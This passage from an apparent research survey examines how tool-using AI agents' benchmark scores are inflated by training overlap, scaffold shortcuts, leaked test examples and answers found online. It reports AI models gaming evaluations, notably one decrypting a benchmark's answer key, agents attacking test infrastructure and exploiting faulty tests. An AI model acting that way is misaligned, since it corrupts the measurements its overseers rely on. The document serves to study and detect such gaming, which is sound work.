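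Hathidara and colleagues then retrained one of the models on short requests, none of which were in the test. Its recall on short requests rose from 43.8% to 87.8%, while its recall on ToolBench's long requests fell only from 95.7% to 86.6%. The 87.8% again measures performance on the style used in training, because the same software wrote the training and test requests. But training on short requests carried over to long ones far better than the reverse, so how much a retriever overfits depends on which training examples its developers choose.

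A model could have high recall and still do poorly on questions about what its tools do. The original version of this model answered 31.4% of four-option questions about its tools correctly, down from 55.4% before it was trained on requests. Guessing gives 25%. The problem varies by base model. Versions built on Qwen3.5-4B with one token per tool still answered 62–74% of these questions correctly after training, and the best of them reached 57.0% recall on short requests, slightly above OpenAI's embedding model.

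### Gains that carried over to other benchmarks

Training on one set of tools can also help with others. Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset*, collected 3,571 working web services from 40 countries and wrote 17,540 tasks for them in 29 languages. They fine-tuned four small Qwen2.5 models on 15,790 of the tasks and tested them on the rest and on three outside benchmarks. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before and after training:

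| Benchmark | Correct share of chosen tools | Correct share of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| International Tool Calling | 54.1% → 97.7% | 42.8% → 90.6% |
| NexusRaven | 64.8% → 90.6% | 49.7% → 60.0% |
| Seal-Tools | 65.9% → 89.9% | 58.4% → 76.2% |
| ToolAlpaca | 59.0% → 77.1% | 40.1% → 50.0% |

The gains on outside tests are too large to dismiss, but they are much smaller than the gains on the dataset's own test. This is especially true for parameters, where the gain was 48 points on the dataset's own test and between 10 and 18 on the others. Transfer was weakest for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on NexusRaven, where it gained only two points in choosing tools, compared with 49 on the dataset's own test.

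Other teams built the three outside benchmarks, so they were independent in that sense. But the scoring measures for tools and parameters come from Seal-Tools, and Zhang and Zhu do not describe checking whether the training data shares tools or requests with the benchmarks. On these benchmarks they report only precision, which a model can raise by making fewer calls. Their own test set is not fully new either. They divided the data by web service, but say only that a significant portion of the test services did not appear in training.

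*Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaster, a method for training models to use unfamiliar tools. The model learns, first by imitating a stronger model and then through reinforcement learning, to try out tools with sample inputs before it starts on the task. Gao and colleagues trained the model on 2,300 ToolBench requests. They tested it on StableToolBench, which uses the same tool catalog as ToolBench, and on two outside benchmarks, TMDB, which uses a movie database, and ToolHop, whose questions require several tools in sequence.

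| Model and training | StableToolBench | TMDB | ToolHop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 43.4% | 69% | 16.7% |
| Imitation of successful transcripts | 53.8% | 65% | 27.4% |
| FTRL, a reinforcement-learning method | 58.4% | 56% | 29.1% |
| ToolMaster | 66.4% | 86% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 47.6% | 79% | 38.6% |
| Imitation of successful transcripts | 59.1% | 70% | 43.7% |
| FTRL | 59.3% | 81% | 40.3% |
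| ToolMaster | 66.3% | 82% | 45.0% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, *ToolMaster* gained 17 to 23 points on all three benchmarks. With the newer Qwen3-8B, it gained almost 19 points on StableToolBench but only 3 and 6 on the two outside benchmarks. The results also depend on which outside benchmark is used. Gao and colleagues tested four other training methods on Qwen2.5-7B, including the two in the table. All four raised the model's score on StableToolBench and ToolHop but lowered it on TMDB. Three of the losses on TMDB were four points or less and could be due to chance, but the loss with FTRL was 13 points.

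Gao and colleagues also sorted ToolHop's tools into three groups by how closely their documentation resembles that of the training tools. Each group contained about a third of the tools, so an outside benchmark can still contain many tools that resemble the training tools. As a control, they trained a model on correct transcripts without the trial phase. On 330 tasks that required tools from all three groups, this model called the most familiar tools more often than the others, while *ToolMaster* used the groups about equally. *ToolMaster* also had its largest advantage on tasks with unfamiliar tools. Some of that advantage may come from the extra calls it makes during the test, which give it information the control model lacks about new tools.

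### Memorized tools and practice on the task format

A model can gain from training on a benchmark's kind of task without memorizing any tool. It learns to make one call at a time, write the call in the required format and pass one tool's output to the next. Watt-tool-8B, a model made for tool calling, shows how much the format can matter. On International Tool Calling's test, it chose tools about as well as GPT-4o (88.3% and 89.0% on a combined measure of precision and recall), but only 5.5% of its answers had the required format because it left out the written reasoning that the benchmark expects. It would have ranked near the bottom if the scoring had rejected every malformed answer, even though it was one of the best models at choosing tools.

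In 2024, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues called this kind of practice "training on the test task". It differs from leakage because the model need not see any test material, and the skill it gains can be real. But it distorts comparisons between models, since one may score higher only because its developers included more of this practice. Their remedy is to give every model the same preparation before the test. For tool use, researchers could fine-tune each model on the same practice tasks, with tools that the test does not use, before comparing scores.

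This requires access to fine-tuning, which rules out many commercial models. A few worked examples in the prompt could teach those models the format, but would prepare them much less well than training. The models also need enough practice for those that had none before to catch up.

The same idea provides a better control for changed tools. An untrained model differs from a trained one in two ways, because it lacks both practice on the format and exposure to the tools. A second control group, trained for just as long on similar tasks with other tools, lacks only the exposure. Suppose the three groups score as follows:

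| Model | Original tools | Changed tools |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | 27% |
| Trained with other tools | 60% | 54% |
| Trained with the benchmark's tools | 80% | 56% |

The first two models keep 90% of their accuracy on the changed tools, so the change generally lowers accuracy by a tenth. At that rate, the third model would score 72% on the changed tools, but it scores 16 points lower, which suggests overfitting to the originals. The second model scores much higher than the first on both the original and changed tools because it practiced the format.

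The matched retrievers in the STUN-Bench study came close to this design, since both were trained on tool requests but only one was trained on the test tools. Lv and colleagues have most of what they need to repeat it with agents. Their medical version has twelve tools that correspond one-to-one to the map tools, with the same dependencies. If they trained one model on each version and tested both models on both, they could estimate how much of a score depends on training with the particular tools. To measure the effect of the order in which the tools must run, they would need a third version with different dependencies.

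## Prompts and scaffolds tuned on the tasks they are scored on

Developers can overfit a system to a benchmark without training its model. In 2024, an agent called STeP topped the leaderboard for WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, with an accuracy of 35.8%. Kapoor and colleagues use STeP as a case study of shortcuts. Its developers had written instructions, called policies, for kinds of task they knew from the benchmark. For example, many tasks on WebArena's forum site require the agent to open a user's profile. The policy for these tasks had the model add "/user/" and the user's name to the site's base address.

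This rule fails if the forum changes its address format, and it does not work on sites that use a different format. New tasks on the same forum would not reveal this weakness, because all profile addresses there follow the same pattern.

STeP's developers wanted to automate web tasks known in advance, and the policy is a sensible way to do that. STeP's score misleads only when leaderboard readers take it as a measure of how well an agent handles websites in general.

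### How a model optimizes a scaffold

People wrote STeP's policies by hand, but language models can now write and test such rules automatically. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, describe the standard loop, in which the weights of the working model never change:

1. The working model attempts a set of search tasks with the current scaffold, and the software saves the transcripts, scores and logs.
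2. A proposer, which can be the same model or a stronger one, reads these records and writes one or more edited scaffolds. An edit can change a prompt, a tool or the control code.
3. The software runs each edited scaffold on the search tasks and adds the results to the records.
4. After a set number of rounds, the software keeps the scaffold with the highest score.

On τ-bench's airline tasks, for example, the proposer might add a check that stops the agent from applying two certificates. It might also add a line to the prompt recommending the $255 connection to Seattle for Mia Li. Both edits can raise the score on her task, but only the check would help other customers. The loop keeps either one because it compares only scores. Since those scores are noisy, picking the highest also favors candidates that got lucky.

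Test tasks enter this loop most directly when developers run the search on the same tasks they report scores for, as Ding and colleagues say the developers of some recent optimization methods did. Developers who do have a split can still overfit to the test tasks if they choose among the finished candidates by test score, or repeat the search with new settings until the test score looks good. The proposer's training data may also include the benchmark, in which case it can write rules for test tasks that were not used in the search.

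### Validation and test scores in HarnessOpt-Bench

*HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well models optimize scaffolds when software enforces the split between development, validation and test tasks. It uses four existing benchmarks: OfficeQA (questions about US government financial documents), BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed document collection), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) and GAIA. On OfficeQA, the optimizing model gets full transcripts for 49 development tasks but only the average score on 98 validation tasks. After the model submits its final scaffold, a server runs that scaffold on 99 test tasks.

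In one OfficeQA run, Claude Opus 5 first had the agent research each question three times and merge the answers. It then made the scaffold recover tool calls that the agent had written in the wrong format, and added a cheat sheet on the tables in the documents. The last three versions only raised the number of attempts per question, to four, five and then six. Repairing tool calls could help on many other tasks, but the cheat sheet is useful only for documents of this type. The repeated attempts raise accuracy by using more computation.

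Ursekar and colleagues ran five models with each of three coding tools, three times per benchmark, for a total of 180 runs. For 162 of these runs, they could compare the final scaffold's test score with the best validation score during the search. The test score was lower in 115 of the 162 (71%).

Ursekar and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap between validation and test scores to overfitting, because the test tasks may have been harder than the validation tasks. If the two sets were equally hard and selection had no effect, about half the runs would score lower on the test set than on the validation set. But all runs on a benchmark share the same split, so a slightly harder test set would lower many of their test scores together. Ursekar and colleagues conclude only that the best validation score is optimistic.

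The gains on the test tasks were still large. Claude Opus 5, using one of its coding tools, raised the agent's score on OfficeQA from 34% to about 78% on average, which is 67% of the possible improvement. Part of the gains depended on the model inside the scaffold. When Ursekar and colleagues put two other models into the finished scaffolds, every scaffold lost part of its gain on OfficeQA, BrowseComp-Plus and Terminal-Bench.

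### Dividing a gain into its sources

A held-out score shows whether a gain survives on new tasks, but it does not explain where the gain came from. Ding and colleagues developed a method that splits it into three parts. They run two extra versions of the system on the search tasks. One is the original scaffold with as much computation as the optimized one uses, for instance ten attempts and a majority vote. The other is the optimized scaffold with its shortcuts switched off. If S is the score of a version, the parts are:

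- extra computation = S(original, more computation) − S(original)
- detected overfitting = S(optimized) − S(optimized, shortcuts off)
- remainder = S(optimized, shortcuts off) − S(original, more computation)

The three parts add up to the total gain. A language model searches the scaffold for shortcuts, such as stored answers or thresholds fitted to the benchmark's statistics, and makes the smallest change that disables each one. A person reviews this step and how computation is matched.

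On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, optimizing the scaffold raised a small Qwen model's score by 27.1 points, equivalent to 13 of the 48 tasks used in the search. Part of the new scaffold warned the model when an edit had not changed any file, which is useful in any programming work. Another part told the model to trim its fix if it added 12 or more lines or deleted 8 or more, because successful fixes in the search set were short. Switching off this length rule lowered the score by the equivalent of three tasks. The optimized scaffold also made 1.44 times as many model calls as the original, and giving the original three attempts at each task instead of two raised its score by three tasks. Subtracting both effects leaves seven tasks, or 54% of the gain, though a difference of one task would change that share by about eight percentage points.

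Ding and colleagues applied the method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimization program, and 21 showed a statistically significant gain. The table shows the average shares for these 21, rounded to whole percentages.

| Benchmark | Combinations | Detected overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
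| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (varied, creative answers) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |
| All | 21 | 54% | 14% | 32% |

The 54% average depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. ALFWorld and LiveMath, which both contain easily exploited patterns, account for 13 of the 21 combinations. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents use a command line to repair code, the method detected little overfitting. The average therefore shows that overfitting can make up most of a gain, but it is a poor guide to how much overfitting to expect on another benchmark.

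The extra computation matters most on CREATE, which rewards a large pool of good and varied answers. One optimized scaffold made twenty calls to Claude Haiku 4.5 per question, and giving the original scaffold the same amount of computation produced about half of the gain. A gain from extra computation may well carry over to new tasks, but a developer could get it without searching for a better scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues found something similar in 2024 on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Retrying a failed solution up to five times, with more randomness each time, was about as accurate as the best of three elaborate agents, one of which cost more than 50 times as much.

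### Overfitting that a held-out score misses

LiveMath shows how a shortcut can pass a held-out test. In 21 of its 35 search questions, one answer option states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved. Whenever this option appears, it is the right answer. All three optimization programs found the pattern. One wrote code that picks the option before the model reads the question, and the other two added instructions that favor it.

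The same option appears in 53 of the 124 test questions and is always correct there too. With the scaffold that matches the option's text, the smallest Qwen model answered all 53 correctly but only 22 of the other 71 (31%). Its overall test accuracy of about 60% is therefore a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

The most extreme case occurred on ALFWorld, where an agent has to find household objects, heat, cool or clean them, and put them away. As Claude Opus 4.8 optimized the scaffold for the same small Qwen model, the scaffold's code grew from 66 to 503 lines. By the end it contained a table of likely places for 47 kinds of object and a fixed procedure for each type of task. The finished program solved every task in the search set without calling the language model. It also solved 93.3% of the test tasks, although Ding and colleagues had kept three types of task and all bedrooms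 out of the search set. They suspect that Opus wrote prior knowledge of the benchmark into the scaffold.

Whether this counts as overfitting depends on what the ALFWorld score is meant to show. The scaffold plays new ALFWorld games well, but its score is no evidence that a small language model can plan household work, because the model did none of the planning. Ding and colleagues describe their overfitting share as a lower bound because some shortcuts may escape detection. It is a lower bound only if one accepts their judgment of which rules are shortcuts, and a rule such as heating food in the microwave is also common sense.

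The method also doesn't measure luck separately, so if a scaffold wins the search partly by chance, that part of its gain is counted in the remainder. On SWE-bench Verified, two scaffolds whose entire gain was remainder scored below the original on the test tasks. Excluding ALFWorld, the gain was smaller on test tasks than on search tasks in 13 of 15 combinations, and less than half as large in eight.

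Choosing scaffolds by validation score helped, but not reliably. In 16 combinations, Ding and colleagues also compared the scaffold with the best validation score to the one with the best search score. The scaffold chosen by validation score had a better test result in ten combinations and a worse one in six. On average, choosing this way raised the test result by 8.0 points on ALFWorld and 8.5 on SWE-bench Verified, but by only 0.8 on LiveMath, where the validation questions contain the same telltale option.

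### One scaffold on increasingly distant tasks

A developer can also freeze an optimized scaffold and test it on tasks increasingly different from those used to optimize it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Final Scores* with 36 tasks, scored from 0 to 1, in which an agent spends several hours improving a program or a model. Claude Opus 4.8 optimized a scaffold for the model LongCat-2.0 in four rounds, using only three tasks on making software more efficient.

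| Where the finished scaffold ran | Average gain |
|---|---|
| The three tasks used in the search | +0.12 |
| Other tasks of the same family | +0.06 |
| Tasks of the same family, with GPT-5.5 instead | +0.03 |
| Other families of tasks | No clear gain |

A developer who reported only the first row would have made the gain look twice as large as it was on related tasks. The scaffold contained no task-specific answers. Its main rules were to work out what the scoring program rewards, to try a larger change when progress stalls, and to restore the best version before finishing. In one task, the agent switched from Python to C, a faster language, after a reminder of the second rule, and its score rose from about 0.37 to 0.68.

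Advice of this kind sounds as if it should help with almost any task, so reading a scaffold is not enough to predict how well its gain will transfer to other tasks. However, the experiment is small, and three search tasks may have had more room for improvement than the others. Li and colleagues expect that a broader set of search tasks would produce a scaffold that transfers better.

### Shortcuts that a whole benchmark shares

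New tasks from the same benchmark do not expose STeP's address rule or the LiveMath option. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) make the general argument in *Bad Genius*. A task-specific shortcut, such as opening a stored document whenever a certain question appears, fails on held-out tasks. A benchmark-wide shortcut relies on a feature that held-out tasks share, such as the way files are laid out or the order in which a tool returns its results, so it raises both the search score and the test score.

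The main example is OfficeQA. More than half of its questions mention a scale such as millions, so the agent has to find the unit of the figures in a table. In the benchmark's 697 documents, 95.2% of the lines that state a unit come directly before a table. A scaffold that tells the model to read the line above the table is therefore likely to do well on any OfficeQA question, but may fail on documents that put the unit in a footnote. Telling the model to keep track of the unit of every number is not overfitting, because the task itself requires it.

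Benchmark developers can expose scaffolds that rely on a benchmark's format by changing the format while keeping every question and answer the same. Suppose the flight search in τ-bench always listed the cheapest connection first. A scaffold could then tell the agent to book the first suitable result, and this rule would work for new customers as well as those already in the benchmark. If the developers shuffled the results, the correct booking would stay the same but the rule would fail.

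A new format may also confuse a scaffold that uses no shortcut. Zhu, Huang and colleagues therefore measure gains over the original scaffold, much as the studies of renamed tools compared a trained model with an untrained one:

lost gain = (optimized − original, released format) − (optimized − original, changed format)

Suppose an optimized scaffold scores 70% and the original scores 60% in the released format. If they score 62% and 58% after the format changes, the gain from optimization falls from ten points to four, a loss of six points. This loss excludes the two points that the original scaffold also dropped.

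The optimization method CHASE tests whether the gain from editing a scaffold survives a change of format. After a proposer edits the scaffold, a second model, the challenger, searches for a format change that removes as much of the gain as possible. Software checks that the questions, answers and scoring rules are unchanged, and the loss is confirmed on a fresh set of tasks. From then on, the proposer may keep only scaffolds that also lose little of their gain under the new format. A final set of tasks is held back until the search ends.

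The first optimized scaffold beat the original by 8.2 points on 49 OfficeQA questions used in the search. After the challenger changed how the search tool formats its results, the same scaffold trailed the original by 5.1 points, and the method discarded it.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues compare CHASE with HarnessEvolve, which uses held-out validation but does not change the format. The final results vary in strength. The table shows how many points each method gained over the original scaffold on sealed tasks.

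| Benchmark | Sealed tasks | Method | Gain, released format | Gain, changed format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn-Ledger | 208 | HarnessEvolve | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Syn-Ledger | 208 | CHASE | 5.3 | 23.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 21 | HarnessEvolve | 8.6 | 3.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 21 | CHASE | 11.4 | 10.5 |

The clearest evidence comes from Syn-Ledger, a set of artificial accounting tasks in which Zhu, Huang and colleagues planted the shortcuts and could remove them all. HarnessEvolve scored 93.6% on held-out tasks with the shortcuts in place and 18.3% without them. The original scaffold fell almost as far, from 81.9% to 15.2%, so the model was already relying on the shortcuts before any optimization. A system can therefore score well on held-out tasks by using a shortcut that runs through the whole benchmark, though the experiment does not show how common such shortcuts are in benchmarks where nobody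 planted them.

On SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of programming tasks, the changed format had a different layout for bug reports and a different order of fields in the tool output. Each scaffold was run five times on each of the 21 tasks, and the fall in HarnessEvolve's gain amounts to five of 105 runs, which could easily be chance. The comparison also favors CHASE, because its own challenger found the changed format and its search rejected scaffolds that did badly on that format. A fairer test would use a format that was new to both methods.

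On OfficeQA's 76 sealed questions, CHASE and HarnessEvolve beat the original scaffold by only about one point in the released format, while two other optimization methods scored about four points below it. On 90 questions about a separate set of documents not used in the search, CHASE scored 30.4%, the original scaffold 27.0% and HarnessEvolve 24.1%. Chance would not readily explain CHASE's lead over HarnessEvolve on these 90 questions, and this comparison does not depend on the challenger's format.

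Changing the format also cannot expose every benchmark-wide shortcut. The telltale option in LiveMath is part of the questions. Rewording it would break the code that matches its text, but an instruction to prefer the option that refers to a stronger result would still work.

### Gains on separate groups of tasks

Another safeguard is to test on different kinds of tasks from those used in the search. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drew its training, development and test sets from separate groups of tasks. For SWE-Bench Pro, the optimizer learned from failures in one software project and chose among scaffolds by their scores on two others. The test tasks came from three more projects. The optimizer and the agent both used Claude Opus 4.6.

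| Benchmark | Original scaffold | AutoSaddler | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 (a simulated smartphone) | 53.0% | 62.0% | 9.0 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 37.3% | 46.9% | 9.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 10.0 points |

These gains cannot come from rules for particular test tasks, unless the optimizing model had already been exposed to the benchmarks. They could still come partly from features that all groups share, such as the format of the smartphone's tools. The Terminal-Bench result is based on only 40 test tasks, so ten points correspond to four tasks. The paper also reports a score of 45% for an earlier scaffold from the same search.

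When Park and colleagues removed two safeguards, the development set and a step in which the optimizer reviews the effects of each change, the GAIA2 score fell from 62.0% to 50.6%, below that of the original scaffold. In a more detailed comparison, removing the development set alone lowered the score from 60.7% to 50.0%. Without the safeguards, the search fixed about as many failures as before but broke more tasks that had previously worked. In one case, the optimizer redirected a common messaging tool to a new one it had written, which disrupted many unrelated tasks.

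*ActiveSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by largely the same team, added a component that selects the training tasks the optimizer uses next, and again kept the three sets separate. With GPT-5.5 as the agent's model, the new method raised the GAIA2 test score from 53.6% to 59.8% and the Terminal-Bench score from 64.2% to 80.0%. In the same experiment, AutoSaddler reached only 55.4% on GAIA2, a gain of 1.8 points compared with nine earlier, but it still gained 8.3 points on Terminal-Bench.

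Both papers used sound splits, yet their results on GAIA2 differed. A holdout supports a claim about one scaffold with one model, but it doesn't establish how much the optimization method will gain elsewhere. Even with Claude Opus 4.6, a second AutoSaddler search on GAIA2 gained about 5.6 points, much less than the first.

### Whether optimization brings out real ability

Supporters of scaffold optimization argue that a poor scaffold hides what a model can do. The large test gains in HarnessOpt-Bench fit this view, but they also depend on how poor the original scaffold was. On GAIA, the optimizing models recovered on average 31% of the possible improvement when they started from a stub that could not solve anything, but only 2% when they started from a working research agent that scored 59.6%. A large gain is therefore weak evidence for the method unless the starting point is known.

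In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a scaffold that makes a model succeed more often on tasks it could already sometimes solve and one that lets it solve tasks it could not solve before. To separate the two, they compare the success rate on a single attempt with the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts.

On LawBench, a test of predicting criminal charges, an optimized scaffold raised a 20-billion-parameter model's single-attempt success rate by 25 points. The smaller model then scored 16 points higher than a 120-billion-parameter model with the original scaffold. With 64 attempts per task, the optimized scaffold raised the share of tasks the smaller model solved by only three points, and the smaller model trailed the larger one by four points. Most of the single-attempt gain therefore came from tasks that the smaller model could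 already solve occasionally.

A gain in reliability is still worth having, because an airline's agent gets one conversation with each customer. GPT-4o's consistency on τ-bench is low, so there is much room for improvement. The gain counts as overfitting only if it disappears with new customers.

In other cases, a scaffold did extend what the model could do. One question in HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires facts from several articles, is about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The optimized scaffold instead searched for the entity it had just identified as the link between the articles. It found the right article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. Its search rule contains nothing specific to this question.

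The most relevant results for tool use come from AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps. With the original scaffold, the agent solved 82.5% of the hard tasks at least once in 128 attempts. With scaffolds from two optimization runs, it solved 88.9% and 92.1%. The same model also reached 92.1% with the original scaffold and a higher reasoning setting, so a developer could have matched the better run without optimizing the scaffold, although at a higher cost per attempt.

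Kim and colleagues also tested a scaffold on three new datasets after optimizing it on LawBench and two other prediction tasks. With a single attempt, it did slightly better than the original scaffold on two of the new datasets, but over 64 attempts it solved fewer tasks than the original on all three.

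## Logs of benchmark runs: leaks found after the fact

To see what an agent did in a particular benchmark run, reviewers need the execution log, which records everything the agent received, did and submitted. The scaffold's code shows only what the agent could do. People found some leaks only by searching the logs after the runs had finished. In the clearest case, the official code for τ-bench had put test tasks into the agent's prompt.

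### What a log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, the scaffold's prompts and tools, and any system prompt. The execution is what the model wrote at each step, the tools it called and what they returned. The outputs are the final submission and the grading, including the grader's instructions and verdict.

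A full log of Mia Li's booking in τ-bench would include the airline's policy, the tool descriptions and any worked examples in the prompt, followed by the conversation, the flight searches and the database comparison that decides the score. A reviewer who has only the conversation can check the booking, but cannot tell whether the prompt already contained it. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to confirm that a log is complete enough for their question before they analyze it.

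### Searching logs with a written rubric

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run from Princeton University, tests many models and scaffolds with the same software. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, far more than people could read. The team analyzed 2,184 logs from four benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model, in this case GPT-5, to search each log for a specified behavior.

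The model uses a rubric to decide what to flag. Kapoor and colleagues started with simple questions about six kinds of behavior, such as breaking instructions or gaming the benchmark, and refined each question, usually into a decision tree in plain language. The finished τ-bench rubric on gaming covers only clear cases, in which an agent has access to leaked answers, manipulates the scoring or succeeds only through forbidden resources.

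The wording of the rubric affects which mistakes the reviewing model makes. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), a test of whether models exploit faulty unit tests, instructs the reviewer to answer "cheating" if it is unsure. This should reduce missed cases but produce more false alarms. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 3 for leaked answers. A log gets a 2 if the agent can reach forbidden material that is not enough to pass the task, and a 3 if the agent reads the answer and passes because of it.

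Only leaks of the second kind raise the score. Kirgis and colleagues recommend, as a first step, counting a flagged behavior separately in passed and failed runs. If nearly all the agents that looked for answers failed, the searching did little to inflate the score.

Reviewers can also combine methods. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), in which agents wrote programs to solve logic problems, checked 567 runs for cheating. A script searched the agents' commands for signs of network use, such as downloads, and passed the matches to a language model that read the logs. A separate analysis examined the finished programs. Each analysis flagged four runs, but only one run was on both lists, so either method alone would have missed three of the seven candidates. The researchers read all flagged runs themselves and spot-checked several others.

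### Test tasks in the τ-bench demonstrations

The official τ-bench repository includes a "few-shot" scaffold, which adds worked examples to the prompt. Kapoor and colleagues used it for their airline runs with several models, where it loaded the examples from `MockAirlineDomainEnv-few_shot.jsonl`. They had spent about $1,000 on these runs before the Docent analysis showed that the file contained examples from the test set.

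According to the leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline*, the team removed the scaffold's scores from the public ranking on December 8, 2025, and replaced them with results from a tool-calling scaffold.

Kapoor and colleagues call the affected accuracy figures meaningless, but they did not estimate how much the leak had raised them, even in the version published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. Even with the leak, the agents were not reliable. In one few-shot run, GPT-5 entered an extra bag as free when the customer should have paid $50. In another, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000.

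Rerunning the models with examples from new tasks in place of the leaked ones, and everything else the same, would better measure how much the leak inflated the few-shot scores than comparing them with the tool-calling scaffold's scores. That comparison would not isolate the inflation, because worked examples can help an agent even if they come from other tasks.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that the error would have gone unnoticed without automated log analysis. Final scores alone would not have exposed it, but comparing the example file with the test tasks before the first run probably would have, with less work. Chakraborty and colleagues did a similar check when they searched ToolBench's request files for its test queries. Log analysis is most valuable for leaks that nobody thought to check for in advance.

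Logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues studied airline runs by 13 models, starting with tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks on which stronger agents did relatively badly. They gave a language model each log and the official answer, but not the verdict, and had it judge whether the run should have passed. After checking the results by hand, they concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks had faults: nine contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

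Removing these tasks raised the average chance of solving a task five times out of five from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents had managed this on fewer than 2% of attempts at the faulty tasks, so removing them was bound to nearly double the average. The higher figure is a better estimate only if the tasks are faulty. Another team had already found many of the same problems, which is some independent evidence that they are.

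### Answers found online during a test

An agent with web access can find a benchmark's answers even if the agent's developers never put them in the prompt. Kapoor and colleagues found eight runs on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, in which agents had come across the correct answer in the benchmark's dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, or in a paper on arXiv. The team had used the public tasks, not the private ones behind the AssistantBench leaderboard.

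The paper describes three of the eight cases. In one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found the answer in the dataset but continued without using it. In another, GPT-4.1 found the answer in a paper's summary and decided not to use it. In the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted that the dataset was meant for testing AI agents. The eight cases are therefore runs in which a model found the answer, and fewer than eight may have benefited from it.

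Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured such leaks on six sets of medical questions. Their main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, searches the web over many steps and leaves a complete log. In one run, it found the answer to its question on the study-help site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and adopted that answer.

The table shows how often the agent retrieved a page with both the question and its answer, and how it scored with and without web search. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, shows how the score with search changes when those questions are left out.

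| Benchmark | Questions with answer found | Score without search | Score with search | Change in points when these questions are left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 (2.7%) | 89.0% | 91.3% | −0.2 |
| MMLU, medical part | 42 of 544 (7.7%) | 92.0% | 94.9% | −0.2 |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 (24.3%) | 72.5% | 87.3% | −2.5 |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 (0.9%) | 28.5% | 40.6% | −0.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 3 of 149 (2.0%) | 15.4% | 24.8% | −1.5 |
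| Medbullets | 9 of 298 (3.0%) | 73.2% | 76.2% | −0.4 |

When the agent found the answer to a question, it usually responded correctly, and on MedMCQA it did so about 95% of the time. Assuming it would otherwise have matched its MedMCQA accuracy without search on these questions, the leaks account for about 5 of the 15 points that search added. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points. Leaks can explain at most one of them, so most of the gain must come from something else, such as ordinary medical information on the web.

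Wang and colleagues report that leakage inflated scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on questions for which its search results included no suspicious web addresses. The comparison assumes that the two groups of questions are equally hard. The agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can account for at most two of the four points. On MedMCQA, by contrast, the agent did better on questions without suspicious addresses.

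Frequent leaks may barely inflate a score. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without it, so the leaks had little room to raise its score. The leakage rate also depends on where an agent searches. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to rely on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same MedQA questions but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

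Turning off search removes legitimate sources along with the leaked answers. To separate the two effects, evaluators would have to block only the pages with answers and rerun the same questions. Hamin and Edelman cite a test in which the evaluation company Scale AI blocked Hugging Face. But answers also appear on exam-preparation sites and forums, so blocking one site can miss part of the effect. Removing the search tool may not prevent leaks either, since the agents that Hamin and Edelman caught looking up walkthroughs of security exercises used the command line and Python.

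Two other reports indicate how common the problem is, but neither isolates its effect on scores. Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* describes a test of the model on 1,266 BrowseComp problems. Nine involved answers leaked on public sites, and in two the model identified the benchmark and decrypted its answer key. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of cybersecurity runs, depending on the model, but these figures include guessing and attacks on the test infrastructure.

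People use the benchmark score to predict how a research agent will do on questions whose answers nobody has posted. Answers the agent copied from a website are no evidence of that, even though the agent should find such a page when a doctor asks a question it already answers.

### How accurate the automated reviewers were

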